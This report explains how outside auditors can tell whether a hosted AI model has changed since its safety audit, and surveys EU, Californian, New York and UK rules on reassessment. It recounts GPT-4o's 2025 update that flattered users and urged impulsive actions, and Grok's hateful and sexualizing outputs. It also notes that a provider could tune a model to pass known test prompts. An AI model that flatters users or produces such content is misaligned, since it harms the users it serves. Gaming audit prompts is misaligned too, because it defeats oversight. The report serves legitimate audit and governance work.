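# Detecting whether a deployed AI model has changed since its safety audit, and why regulators need to identify it

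## Why a safety audit depends on knowing which model was tested

A safety audit of an AI model is a structured examination of how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or how it responds to a user in distress. The auditor may work for a regulator, a specialist firm or a university. With most leading models, the auditor never has a copy of the model. The developer keeps it on its own servers or a cloud company's, and outsiders send text to it and read its replies. They do this through an *endpoint*, which consists of an address and a model name. This kind of access, without seeing the code or the model's internal numbers, is called *black-box access*.

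An endpoint usually has much more behind it than a model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the usual parts: the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), one or more system prompts (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's words), a document retrieval system, classifiers that screen for misuse, settings that control how the model picks its words, the serving software and the hardware. Together these parts are the *served configuration*. Providers change them on their own schedules, often without changing the public name.

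An audit finding therefore applies to the configuration tested on a particular day, while the public uses whatever configuration is now served under the same name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that regulators carry out an initial compliance assessment and then assume the endpoint will keep serving the same model, which users have no practical way to check. Ristea and Mavroudis see the same assumption in the European Union's AI Act, under which an audit is assumed to stay informative until someone declares a change.

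### Claims that lose their object

Security research on ordinary software rarely has this problem. An auditor who examines a router's firmware can publish the file's *hash*, a short string computed from its contents that changes if the file changes. Anyone with the same router can compute the hash of their own firmware and compare the two. Public records of software flaws work in a similar way, by listing the affected versions. Both methods let later readers check whether a finding applies to their copy, though neither makes the software safe.

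Git, the system in which most programmers store their code, has two kinds of name. A commit hash always refers to the same contents, while a branch name refers to newer contents as people add work. The name of a hosted model works like a branch name because the model it refers to can change, but auditors have been citing it as if it always referred to the same model.

Ristea and Mavroudis formalize the problem. A *resolution* maps an identifier, such as a model name, to a configuration. It is stable over a context (a span of time, a region, a group of users) if every observation within that context reaches the same configuration. A safety claim is *bound* if the identifier it relies on has a stable resolution over the context in which people mean to use the claim, and *unbound* otherwise.

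The claim that a certain model refuses requests for help with nerve agents contains two assertions: that somebody tested a configuration and it refused, and that a person who uses the model's name today reaches that configuration. The first can be wrong because the test was poor. The second can be false even if the first is true, in which case the claim describes a system that nobody can find any more. The two failures look much alike from outside, because either way someone who repeats the test gets a different answer. A better evaluation addresses the first failure, but the second requires a way to identify the system.

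Ristea and Mavroudis count a resolution as unstable when the name leads to more than one "materially different" configuration, but they do not settle which differences are material. If every change of hardware counted, hardly any claim about a hosted model would stay bound for long. They logged OpenAI's own label for its backend for two months, and it varied even under dated model names. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance how much change in behaviour to accept, an amount called the *tolerance*.

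Three uses of an audit finding depend on this binding.

Replication is the simplest example of why researchers need to know which model was tested. Suppose one group reports a refusal rate, and another group queries the same endpoint and gets a different rate. If the model behind the endpoint has not changed, either the original result was wrong or the methods differ. If the model may have changed, that could also explain the difference, and the second group cannot tell which explanation is correct. Ristea and Mavroudis think this problem is most serious in research on misuse and on mental health, where independent replication is a central safeguard.

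Audits also have to remain valid over time. A regulator that certifies a model in March, or an outside firm that examines it before release, will want to know in September whether the public is still using the same model. The certificate stands if it is, but if no one can tell, the regulator must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every conversation as one with an uncertified system.

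The remaining use is checking whether different hosts serve the same model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and dozens of companies then sell access to what they describe as the same model. Closed models can also have more than one host. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, serves OpenAI's models. A host may have compressed the model to save money or removed its guardrails, and a customer who relies on an audit of the original deployment cannot tell. The audit's findings may therefore not apply to another host's version, even if neither host has changed anything since the audit.

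### Incidents with different causes

Providers themselves have described how the configuration they serve can change while the model's name stays the same. The cause of a change matters to an auditor because each cause leaves different traces.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several training changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together these weakened the signal that had kept such behaviour in check. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,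 which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT had served the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a changed prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since launch. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

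The company's standard evaluations before release looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. An outside auditor who reran similar tests on 26 April might well have obtained the same scores as before, even though the model had changed in a way that mattered, so matching benchmark scores are weak evidence that the configuration is the same.

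Ristea and Mavroudis write that the update invalidated earlier evaluations of the model's persona, which is a slight overstatement by their own definitions. The evaluations may have been accurate for the version tested, and OpenAI restored that version on the Tuesday. But researchers could rely only on OpenAI's statements to know which version they were using on any given day.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the reply bot's prompt so that it would give a specific answer on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, called the change unauthorized and said that whoever made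 it had circumvented the company's code review. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could follow every change.

Less than two months later, in July, the bot praised Adolf Hitler, this time for a different reason. In a thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI explained that an update to code upstream of the bot had introduced a set of deprecated instructions late on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours. NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports that xAI stressed the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If so, an auditor who held a hash of Grok's weights would have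 found that it matched throughout.

The published prompts did not help much either. One of the instructions that xAI blamed was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that text in the history of the published prompts and did not find it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had made a separate, public change over the preceding weekend, instructing Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. An outsider who relied on the public record would have found a plausible cause that differed from the one xAI later named.

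Grok was also available through more than one service. Gold noted in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that users could still talk to the bot in a private tab when xAI froze its X account. A safety test has to use the same service as the people whose safety is in question.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate bugs that degraded some of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025, although the company had changed neither the models' weights nor their instructions. The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a misconfiguration on 25 August that caused occasional Thai or Chinese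 words to appear in answers to English questions. The third was in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, and sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

The faults did not affect all users equally. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, while the other two bugs did not affect outside hosts. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Because routing was "sticky", a user whose request went to a wrong server tended to stay there for follow-up messages, and some customers could get poor results for a week while others noticed nothing.

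Anthropic took weeks to trace these problems, although it had full access to its own systems. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. An outsider would have had a harder time. If requests had been misrouted at random at the initial rate, 100 queries would have had about a 55% chance of including at least one affected answer, and one odd answer in 100 is easy to miss. Claude Code later had another run of problems, which Anthropic attributed to specific technical causes in a statement quoted in April by Fortune (2026).

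The Grok incident has the greatest legal weight, and it is the one in which outsiders know least about what changed. From late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok would alter photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or place them in sexualized poses. In mid-January, X's safety team announced "technological measures" against such edits in a statement quoted by DW, and said that it now blocked certain images where they are illegal. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* added that xAI had restricted image creation and editing to paying subscribers. In the passages that both outlets quoted, the company describes what the measures do and where they apply, but does not name a model version. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the fix was not yet working.

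A regulator testing the remedy would need to know which configuration produced the images and which one was supposed to stop them. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that outsiders could establish neither, which in effect broke the audit trail. The company's internal records may still identify both configurations, so the break is certain only for people without access to those records. Because of blocking by country, the same name now intentionally covers different behaviour in different places, so a test from Paris may not show what a user elsewhere gets.

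The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X carried out a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them. The case was still open in December 2026, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote that Grok comes in three variants and that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok. An auditor in that position has no earlier assessment of any variant to carry forward.

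Incidents that make the news are probably a small part of the total. When Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025, they flagged 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes they asked about, but Nebius AI replied that it regularly makes changes.

### What an outsider can measure

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draw is. With z for a token's score and T for the temperature, the probability of token i is

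P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the leading token has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 it has 88%, and at 0.1 more than 99.9%. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

Some services return the logarithm of these probabilities along with the text. This *log probability*, or logprob, is far more useful to a tester than the token alone. In the example, the leading token's logprob of −0.31 shows how likely that token was, which the text does not. A small change to the model will shift the logprob long before it changes which token leads.

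One common alteration is *quantization*, storing the weights at lower numerical precision, such as 8 bits each instead of 16, to make the model cheaper to run. The model keeps its name and most of its abilities, but its output probabilities shift a little. A new system prompt can also shift them without changing the weights.

The numbers also vary when the model has not changed. At any temperature above 0, the random draw alone makes identical queries produce different answers. Temperature 0 does not fully remove this variation, because servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the exact arithmetic for one request depends on what else is in the batch. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the logprobs fluctuate around an average. Comparing one answer from audit day with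 one from today is therefore useless, so the tester has to collect many answers on both occasions and compare the two collections. The answers and other records from audit day are the *baseline*.

The comparison is a statistical test, and the whole process is called *change detection*. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model is the same as at the start or that it is not. A common way to choose is the *permutation test*. The tester measures the gap between the old answers and the new ones, then pools all the answers, splits them at random into two halves and measures the gap between the halves. The tester repeats the random split many times, and reports a change if the splits almost never produce a gap as large as the real one.

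Two rates describe such a test. The *false alarm rate* is how often it reports a change when there was none. Even at a rate of 1%, a test that runs every hour will raise about 88 false alarms a year. *Power* is how often the test reports a change when there was one, and it depends on the size of the change and the number of answers collected. A test may almost always detect a replacement of the whole model but rarely detect light quantization. Making the alarm less sensitive lowers both rates.

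Researchers often compare detection methods using the *AUC*, a score that does not depend on the alarm threshold. It is the probability that a test gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen changed model than to a randomly chosen unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means the test separates changed from unchanged models perfectly. A high AUC is a good sign, but an auditor who must act on an alarm also needs to know the test's false alarm rate and power at the threshold in use.

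### Two routes from an old finding to today's service

An auditor outside the company can try to identify the model from its answers. The auditor keeps a library with a *model fingerprint*, a compact record of answers to chosen prompts, for each model already assessed, and compares the endpoint's answers with every entry. A good match is evidence that the service runs a model whose findings are already known. This method suits a new host because the auditor need not have tested its endpoint before.

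A fingerprint match does not guarantee that every audit finding still applies. Some designers build fingerprints to ignore small changes, as Chauvin and colleagues observe, so that a lightly retrained copy still counts as the same model. Such a match does not show that findings that depended on a filter or a system prompt still hold. A method that always names the closest entry in the library will also name the wrong model when given an *unseen configuration*, one that is missing from the library.

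The other route is to show that nothing has changed. The auditor takes a baseline from the audited configuration and later applies change detection to the same endpoint. If the test finds no difference, the audit's findings still apply to that endpoint, including its filters and prompts to the extent that they affect the sampled answers. This inference is only as strong as the test's power to detect the changes that would matter. A test with 60% power against a certain kind of quantization will miss it four times in ten. If the test does find a difference, it doesn't identify the cause, which could be a new chip or a missing safeguard.

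The incidents of 2025 illustrate fairly well how fingerprinting and change detection differ. A fingerprint designed to tolerate different system prompts would probably have matched Grok before, during and after the July episode, correctly, since according to xAI the model was the same. Change detection might have caught the altered instructions, provided that the tester was querying the bot on X. With GPT-4o, a sufficiently sensitive comparison with a baseline from early April should have detected a change during the update and no difference after the rollback, which would have indicated that the old findings applied again. Both methods would probably have missed Anthropic's routing error at 0.8% of requests.

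Both routes depend on the provider not trying to deceive the tester. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider who can identify the test prompts can tune a new configuration until it gives the old answers to those prompts. An auditor can gather good evidence from outside when the only concern is ordinary maintenance or error, but if the provider is deliberately concealing a change, proving the model's identity requires access that only the provider can grant.

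## Changes that call for a new assessment of general-purpose and frontier models

Each law on the most capable AI models requires a new assessment only when a change meets a threshold, such as creating a "substantially modified version". In almost every case, the company that changed the model decides whether the change meets that threshold. An outsider who detects a change can therefore rarely conclude that anyone has broken a rule, but can show that the model changed on a date when the company declared no change.

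### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, have different rules on modification. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep its technical documentation up to date. For models with *systemic risk*, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce the risk. This is a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market and effects that can spread at scale. Neither article lists the changes after which a provider must evaluate a model again.

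The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. Article 91 allows the Commission to request documents and other information from a provider. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents do not settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission was to begin enforcing them only on 2 August 2026. Enforcement includes requests for information, access to models and recalls. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. None of these duties applied when OpenAI made GPT-4o, one of the older models, more flattering in April 2025.

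The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code that providers can follow to show compliance. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025, chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake) covers only models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must give the AI Office a *Model Report* by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must justify why the systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe each version of the model on offer and include the system prompt.

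Measure 7.6 requires an update when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". Its examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power per answer, new uses, a serious incident, and new evidence that earlier evaluations were inaccurate. The deadline for the update depends on the event.

| What happens | What the company must do | By when |
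|---|---|---|
| It deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification | Complete a full risk assessment and update the report | Before it offers the changed model |
| Something else undermines the justification, such as an incident | Complete a full risk assessment and update the report | Within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of it |
| Six months pass, and the model is among its most capable on the market | Complete a full risk assessment and update the report | At least every six months, with three exceptions |
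| It approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access to the update | Within five business days |

A full assessment does not have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

In the Code, "model" covers more than a set of weights. Versions of one model can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safety measures, which include input and output filters. A company that removed an important filter could therefore have to send the AI Office an updated report even if the weights stayed the same. Quantizing the model or running it on a new chip would require an update only if it materially changed what the model can do or tends to do.

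The weak point of Measure 7.6 is that it depends on what the company has grounds to believe. Suppose the Code had applied to GPT-4o in April 2025. Further training had changed the model's behaviour, and the Code's examples of risks to consider include risks to public mental health. But OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle, and its standard evaluations looked good. It could have argued that it had no reasonable grounds to believe anything material had changed until users complained. On that reading, OpenAI would never have had a duty to finish an assessment before release, and any later duty would have arisen when it was already withdrawing the update.

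The six-month rule looks less dependent on the company's judgement, but its exceptions bring that judgement back. A company can skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk identified. It can also skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" since the last report. (*Propensities* are what a model tends to do, and *affordances* are what its surroundings let it do, for example through tools.)

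The exception for unchanged models comes closest in these regimes to giving change detection a legal use. An auditor who took a baseline on the date of the last report could later test whether the public endpoint still behaves the same way. Under the general rule, a change must be material to trigger an update, but the exception has no such qualifier, so on a literal reading even a modest change in capabilities would end it. A detected difference would still only be a reason to ask questions, because a new chip can shift a model's outputs without changing its capabilities.

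### Borrowing another model's assessment

Under Appendix 2 of the Code of Practice, a company can rely on the assessment of a *safe reference model* instead of treating a similar model as new. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full process, with its report received by the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. An older model that never went through the process can therefore qualify, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The company must also have enough information about the reference model, and the Code presumes that it does if it developed the model itself.

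The newer model counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The company must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", although the company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be "no known differences" in design, capabilities, tendencies or safety measures that the company could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

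An outsider with the list of benchmarks and access to both models could repeat the benchmark comparison, but matching scores are weak evidence, as the GPT-4o update showed. The condition about known differences depends entirely on what the company knows about its own service. Anthropic took weeks to trace the bugs in Claude's service in 2025, and during that time it could truthfully have said that it knew of no relevant difference.

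Whenever the Code compares models, "model" means a single version, so the comparison depends on identifying that version correctly. A public model name is not enough to identify it if the name has referred to several configurations. The company can check its internal records, but an outside auditor would need a fingerprint or baseline taken while the reference version was in service.

A successful claim of similarity also reduces outside scrutiny. The company no longer has to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk, or give outside evaluators the free access the Code otherwise requires. It also does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. The AI Office still receives the justification for the claim. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

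Where no such exemption applies, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, which can be through an endpoint, to the most capable model version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures. The signatory may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. An evaluator could use this access to collect a baseline and then check whether the public endpoint gives the same distribution of answers.

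The AI Office sees much more than the evaluators do. Each updated Model Report comes with a date, and with a version number and changelog for the report itself. A company could therefore update a model several times without adding to the changelog, if it considers the updates immaterial. The public may see only a summary, which the company must publish "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

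### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

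SB 53 does not define "substantially modified" and leaves developers to decide which changes qualify. Under Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it determines "when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report after a substantial modification, but they need not publish a framework, so outsiders may have no criterion to hold them to. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

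The transparency report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. None of this identifies the configuration being served. The release date comes closest, but it does not show whether the endpoint still serves what the developer released on that date.

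An outsider can compare the date of a detected change with the dates of the developer's reports. If an endpoint changed in June and the developer published nothing, either the change fell below the developer's own threshold or the developer broke the law. To tell which, the outsider needs the framework and knowledge of what changed. This is easier if the framework has a precise criterion, such as a given amount of additional training. But a developer has some reason to avoid precision, because SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, and a vague promise is harder to break. The developer can also revise the criterion, but if this materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

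SB 53 has another, very narrow trigger that concerns changes. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and these include unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The unauthorized change to Grok in May 2025 would not have met this part of the definition, whatever its consequences, because it was made to a prompt.

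The legislature requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must take into account whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. It does not have to consider whether they can verify when a covered model has been substantially modified, which is the harder question for an auditor.

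*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. It adds that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". For claims about whether a model has changed, the arrangements for trusting companies are much further along than those for verifying what they say. Section 22757.12 requires developers to publish and report, but it gives no agency a right to query a model or inspect its deployment records. Under that section, a state official checking whether a model had changed since its transparency report would start from the same public endpoint as anyone else.

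New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same trigger. It requires a transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" and likewise lets large developers describe how they decide when a modification is substantial. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

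New York's act will give the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules, which the law firm DWT contrasts with the position in California. The department could presumably use this authority to fill the gap by defining "substantially modified" or by requiring developers to publish an identifier for each version they serve. The state can also seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. These powers may not last long, since President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

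Neither state's law covers every company that can change the model the public uses. DWT notes that a company is not a frontier developer if it only hosts or deploys models that others developed. If such a host compresses a model or removes its guardrails, it does not have to produce a transparency report for the result. The original developer has not modified anything, so it has nothing new to report either. A customer may then be able to discover the change only by comparing the host's answers with those of the audited model.

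### Voluntary access in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no comparable trigger, because it has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The government's AI Security Institute tests models before release if the developers agree. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but points out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model.

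In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly warns that as long as companies cooperate only voluntarily, the government cannot be sure that it will see new models before their release, that it will hear about incidents, or that a company will act if the two sides disagree about a model's safety. The committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, including no statutory powers for model access, no independent verification of safety claims, and no powers to restrict or halt deployment.

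Statutory access before release would solve only part of the identification problem, because it would not show whether the public still uses the version that the institute examined. None of the ten gaps specifically covers changes after release, although a power to verify safety claims could include them if Parliament wrote it broadly. The committee also notes that most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Tests that need only a public endpoint would suit a regulator in that position, because it can run them without first winning a legal dispute over access.

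### Any change, a fixed date or a material change in risk

If any change required a new assessment, nobody would have to predict which changes matter. OpenAI misjudged an update to GPT-4o even though it had the model, the training data and the doubts of its own expert testers. The rule would also suit outside enforcement, because it depends only on whether the model has changed, which is what change detection measures. If a provider did not disclose an update, an auditor with a baseline might still detect it.

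None of the regimes above uses this trigger, and the number of changes is a good reason not to. GPT-4o alone had five major updates in about a year. Applied literally, the trigger would also cover every filter revision and every move to different hardware.

A more serious objection is that a strict rule would delay safety fixes. OpenAI began to correct the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, starting with the system prompt. The Code of Practice requires that evaluation teams have enough time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. If OpenAI had needed to complete such an evaluation before changing the prompt, the flattering version could have stayed in service for another four weeks. Developers often need to act just as quickly when somebody discovers a new way around a model's safeguards. A strict rule would give them a reason to leave a known fault in place,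 or to save up small repairs for one large release that is harder to test.

The Code avoids most of this problem by requiring an assessment before release only for deliberate changes that undermine the safety justification. A repair that only reduces risk does not undermine it. But the company has to judge, often in a hurry, whether its repair has any other effect, and the GPT-4o update shows that training changes can cause harm in combination.

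A regulator could meet the objection by separating notice of a change from its assessment. The provider would log every change as it happened, release urgent repairs at once, and later assess those that might have altered the risk. Independent identification could make some of this quicker. For instance, if an auditor confirms that a rollback has restored an assessed version, nobody needs to repeat the evaluation.

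Reassessing models on a fixed calendar works even if nobody notices or admits a change, and both the company and the regulator can plan for the cost. Unlike an "any change" rule, it also catches risks that grow while the model stays the same, for example because users have found better ways to draw out its abilities.

Scheduled assessments can miss changes made between them. At the rate of GPT-4o's major updates, two or three would fall in an average six-month interval, and the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts were live for only 16 hours. A schedule also doesn't establish that the assessed version is the one the public uses. The provider usually decides which version the evaluators receive, so the evaluators still need to compare it with the public endpoint.

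Acting only on a material change in risk directs scarce expertise to the changes most likely to hurt people. Removing one filter may be more dangerous than replacing the whole model with a slightly better one. This trigger can also cover events that comparing a model's answers would not reveal, such as its integration into a new product or an accident involving a similar model. It is the most sensible of the three triggers for a full safety assessment, which takes weeks of skilled work.

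A trigger based on material changes in risk also relies most heavily on the provider. Somebody has to assess the risk to know whether it has changed materially, yet the trigger is supposed to limit how often such assessments are needed. The Code of Practice partly addresses this through lighter evaluations at trigger points that companies choose and justify in their own safety frameworks. These evaluations are useful but can miss a behaviour that nobody thought to measure, as happened with sycophancy. In California and New York, the company both writes and applies the criterion.

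Independent identification cannot establish whether a change was material, but it can show when a model changed without relying on the provider's account. In a workable arrangement, the provider would log each change to the served configuration, and the model would be fully reassessed after a material change, or at set intervals even without one. Auditors would compare the log with their own measurements. If they found an unexplained change, the AI Office could request documents under Article 91 and, if the answer did not settle the matter, evaluate the model under Article 92. New York's Department of Financial Services could try to add a similar logging requirement to its rules. The auditors would first need to agree on how much variation in their measurements to tolerate, or they would spend much of their time asking about differences caused by new chips. A provider determined to hide a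 change could still defeat both the log and the tests, and the regulator would then need attestation or other proof from inside the company.

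## Changes that call for a new assessment of high-risk systems and medical devices

Under product safety law, a certificate covers a particular product and no longer applies if the product changes enough. The European Union applies this rule to AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies it to medical devices. Both let a company plan some changes in advance and make them later without a new assessment. The difficult case for both is a product that depends on a model on another company's servers, because the product can change without its maker doing anything.

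### How a change ends an EU assessment

The AI Act treats a system as *high-risk* if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The system's *provider* is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

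Before the system goes on sale, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, human oversight, accuracy and other matters. Under *Article 43* (European Commission's AI Act website), providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas carry out this assessment themselves. Biometric systems may need to be assessed by a *notified body*, an organization that a national authority has designated to certify products. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in their own safety law.

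Article 3(23) of the amended AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a *substantial modification* as a change after the system goes on sale that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current user will keep using the modified system.

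Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. This is broader than the definition in Article 3(23), which requires that the change actually affect compliance. Detecting a change could therefore be enough to meet the recital's wording, but not the definition's.

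*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), points out that a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, under the Commission's general guide to product rules. But the company can skip those tests only if it knows what changed. If it knows only that its supplier's model now gives different answers, it cannot tell which tests to skip.

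### Changes planned in advance

Two provisions of the Act let a provider avoid a new assessment by planning a change. The definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, provided that the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 explains learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description doesn't cover a supplier swapping one model for another, so a provider who wanted to plan for a swap would probably have to rely on the definition.

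Neither provision states how precisely the provider must describe a future change, so, as Schnurr observes, providers can choose strategically how broadly to write the initial assessment. A vendor of recruitment software might write that it will move to newer language models from time to time, and then treat every replacement as planned. Because the vendor assesses its own product, no outside body would question that sentence before the product went on sale. It should fail a later inspection, though. Schnurr notes that even planned learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A vendor cannot have assessed the risks of a model that did not yet exist unless it also set the tests the model would have to pass.

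### Responsibility along the supply chain

A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. *Article 25*, in the Commission's edition, applies the same rule to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or that repurposes a system outside the high-risk category, such as a general chatbot, for a high-risk use. The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new one, including by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

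Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a part of it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added AI models to the list of parts. It also introduced fines for breaching the duties to cooperate and to conclude this agreement. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

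The article does not expressly require a supplier to give notice before it changes a model. Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies in the chain should tell one another about modifications, and sees no direct duty on a third party that modifies a system to inform the original provider. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms for suppliers, and a notice clause would fit well among them.

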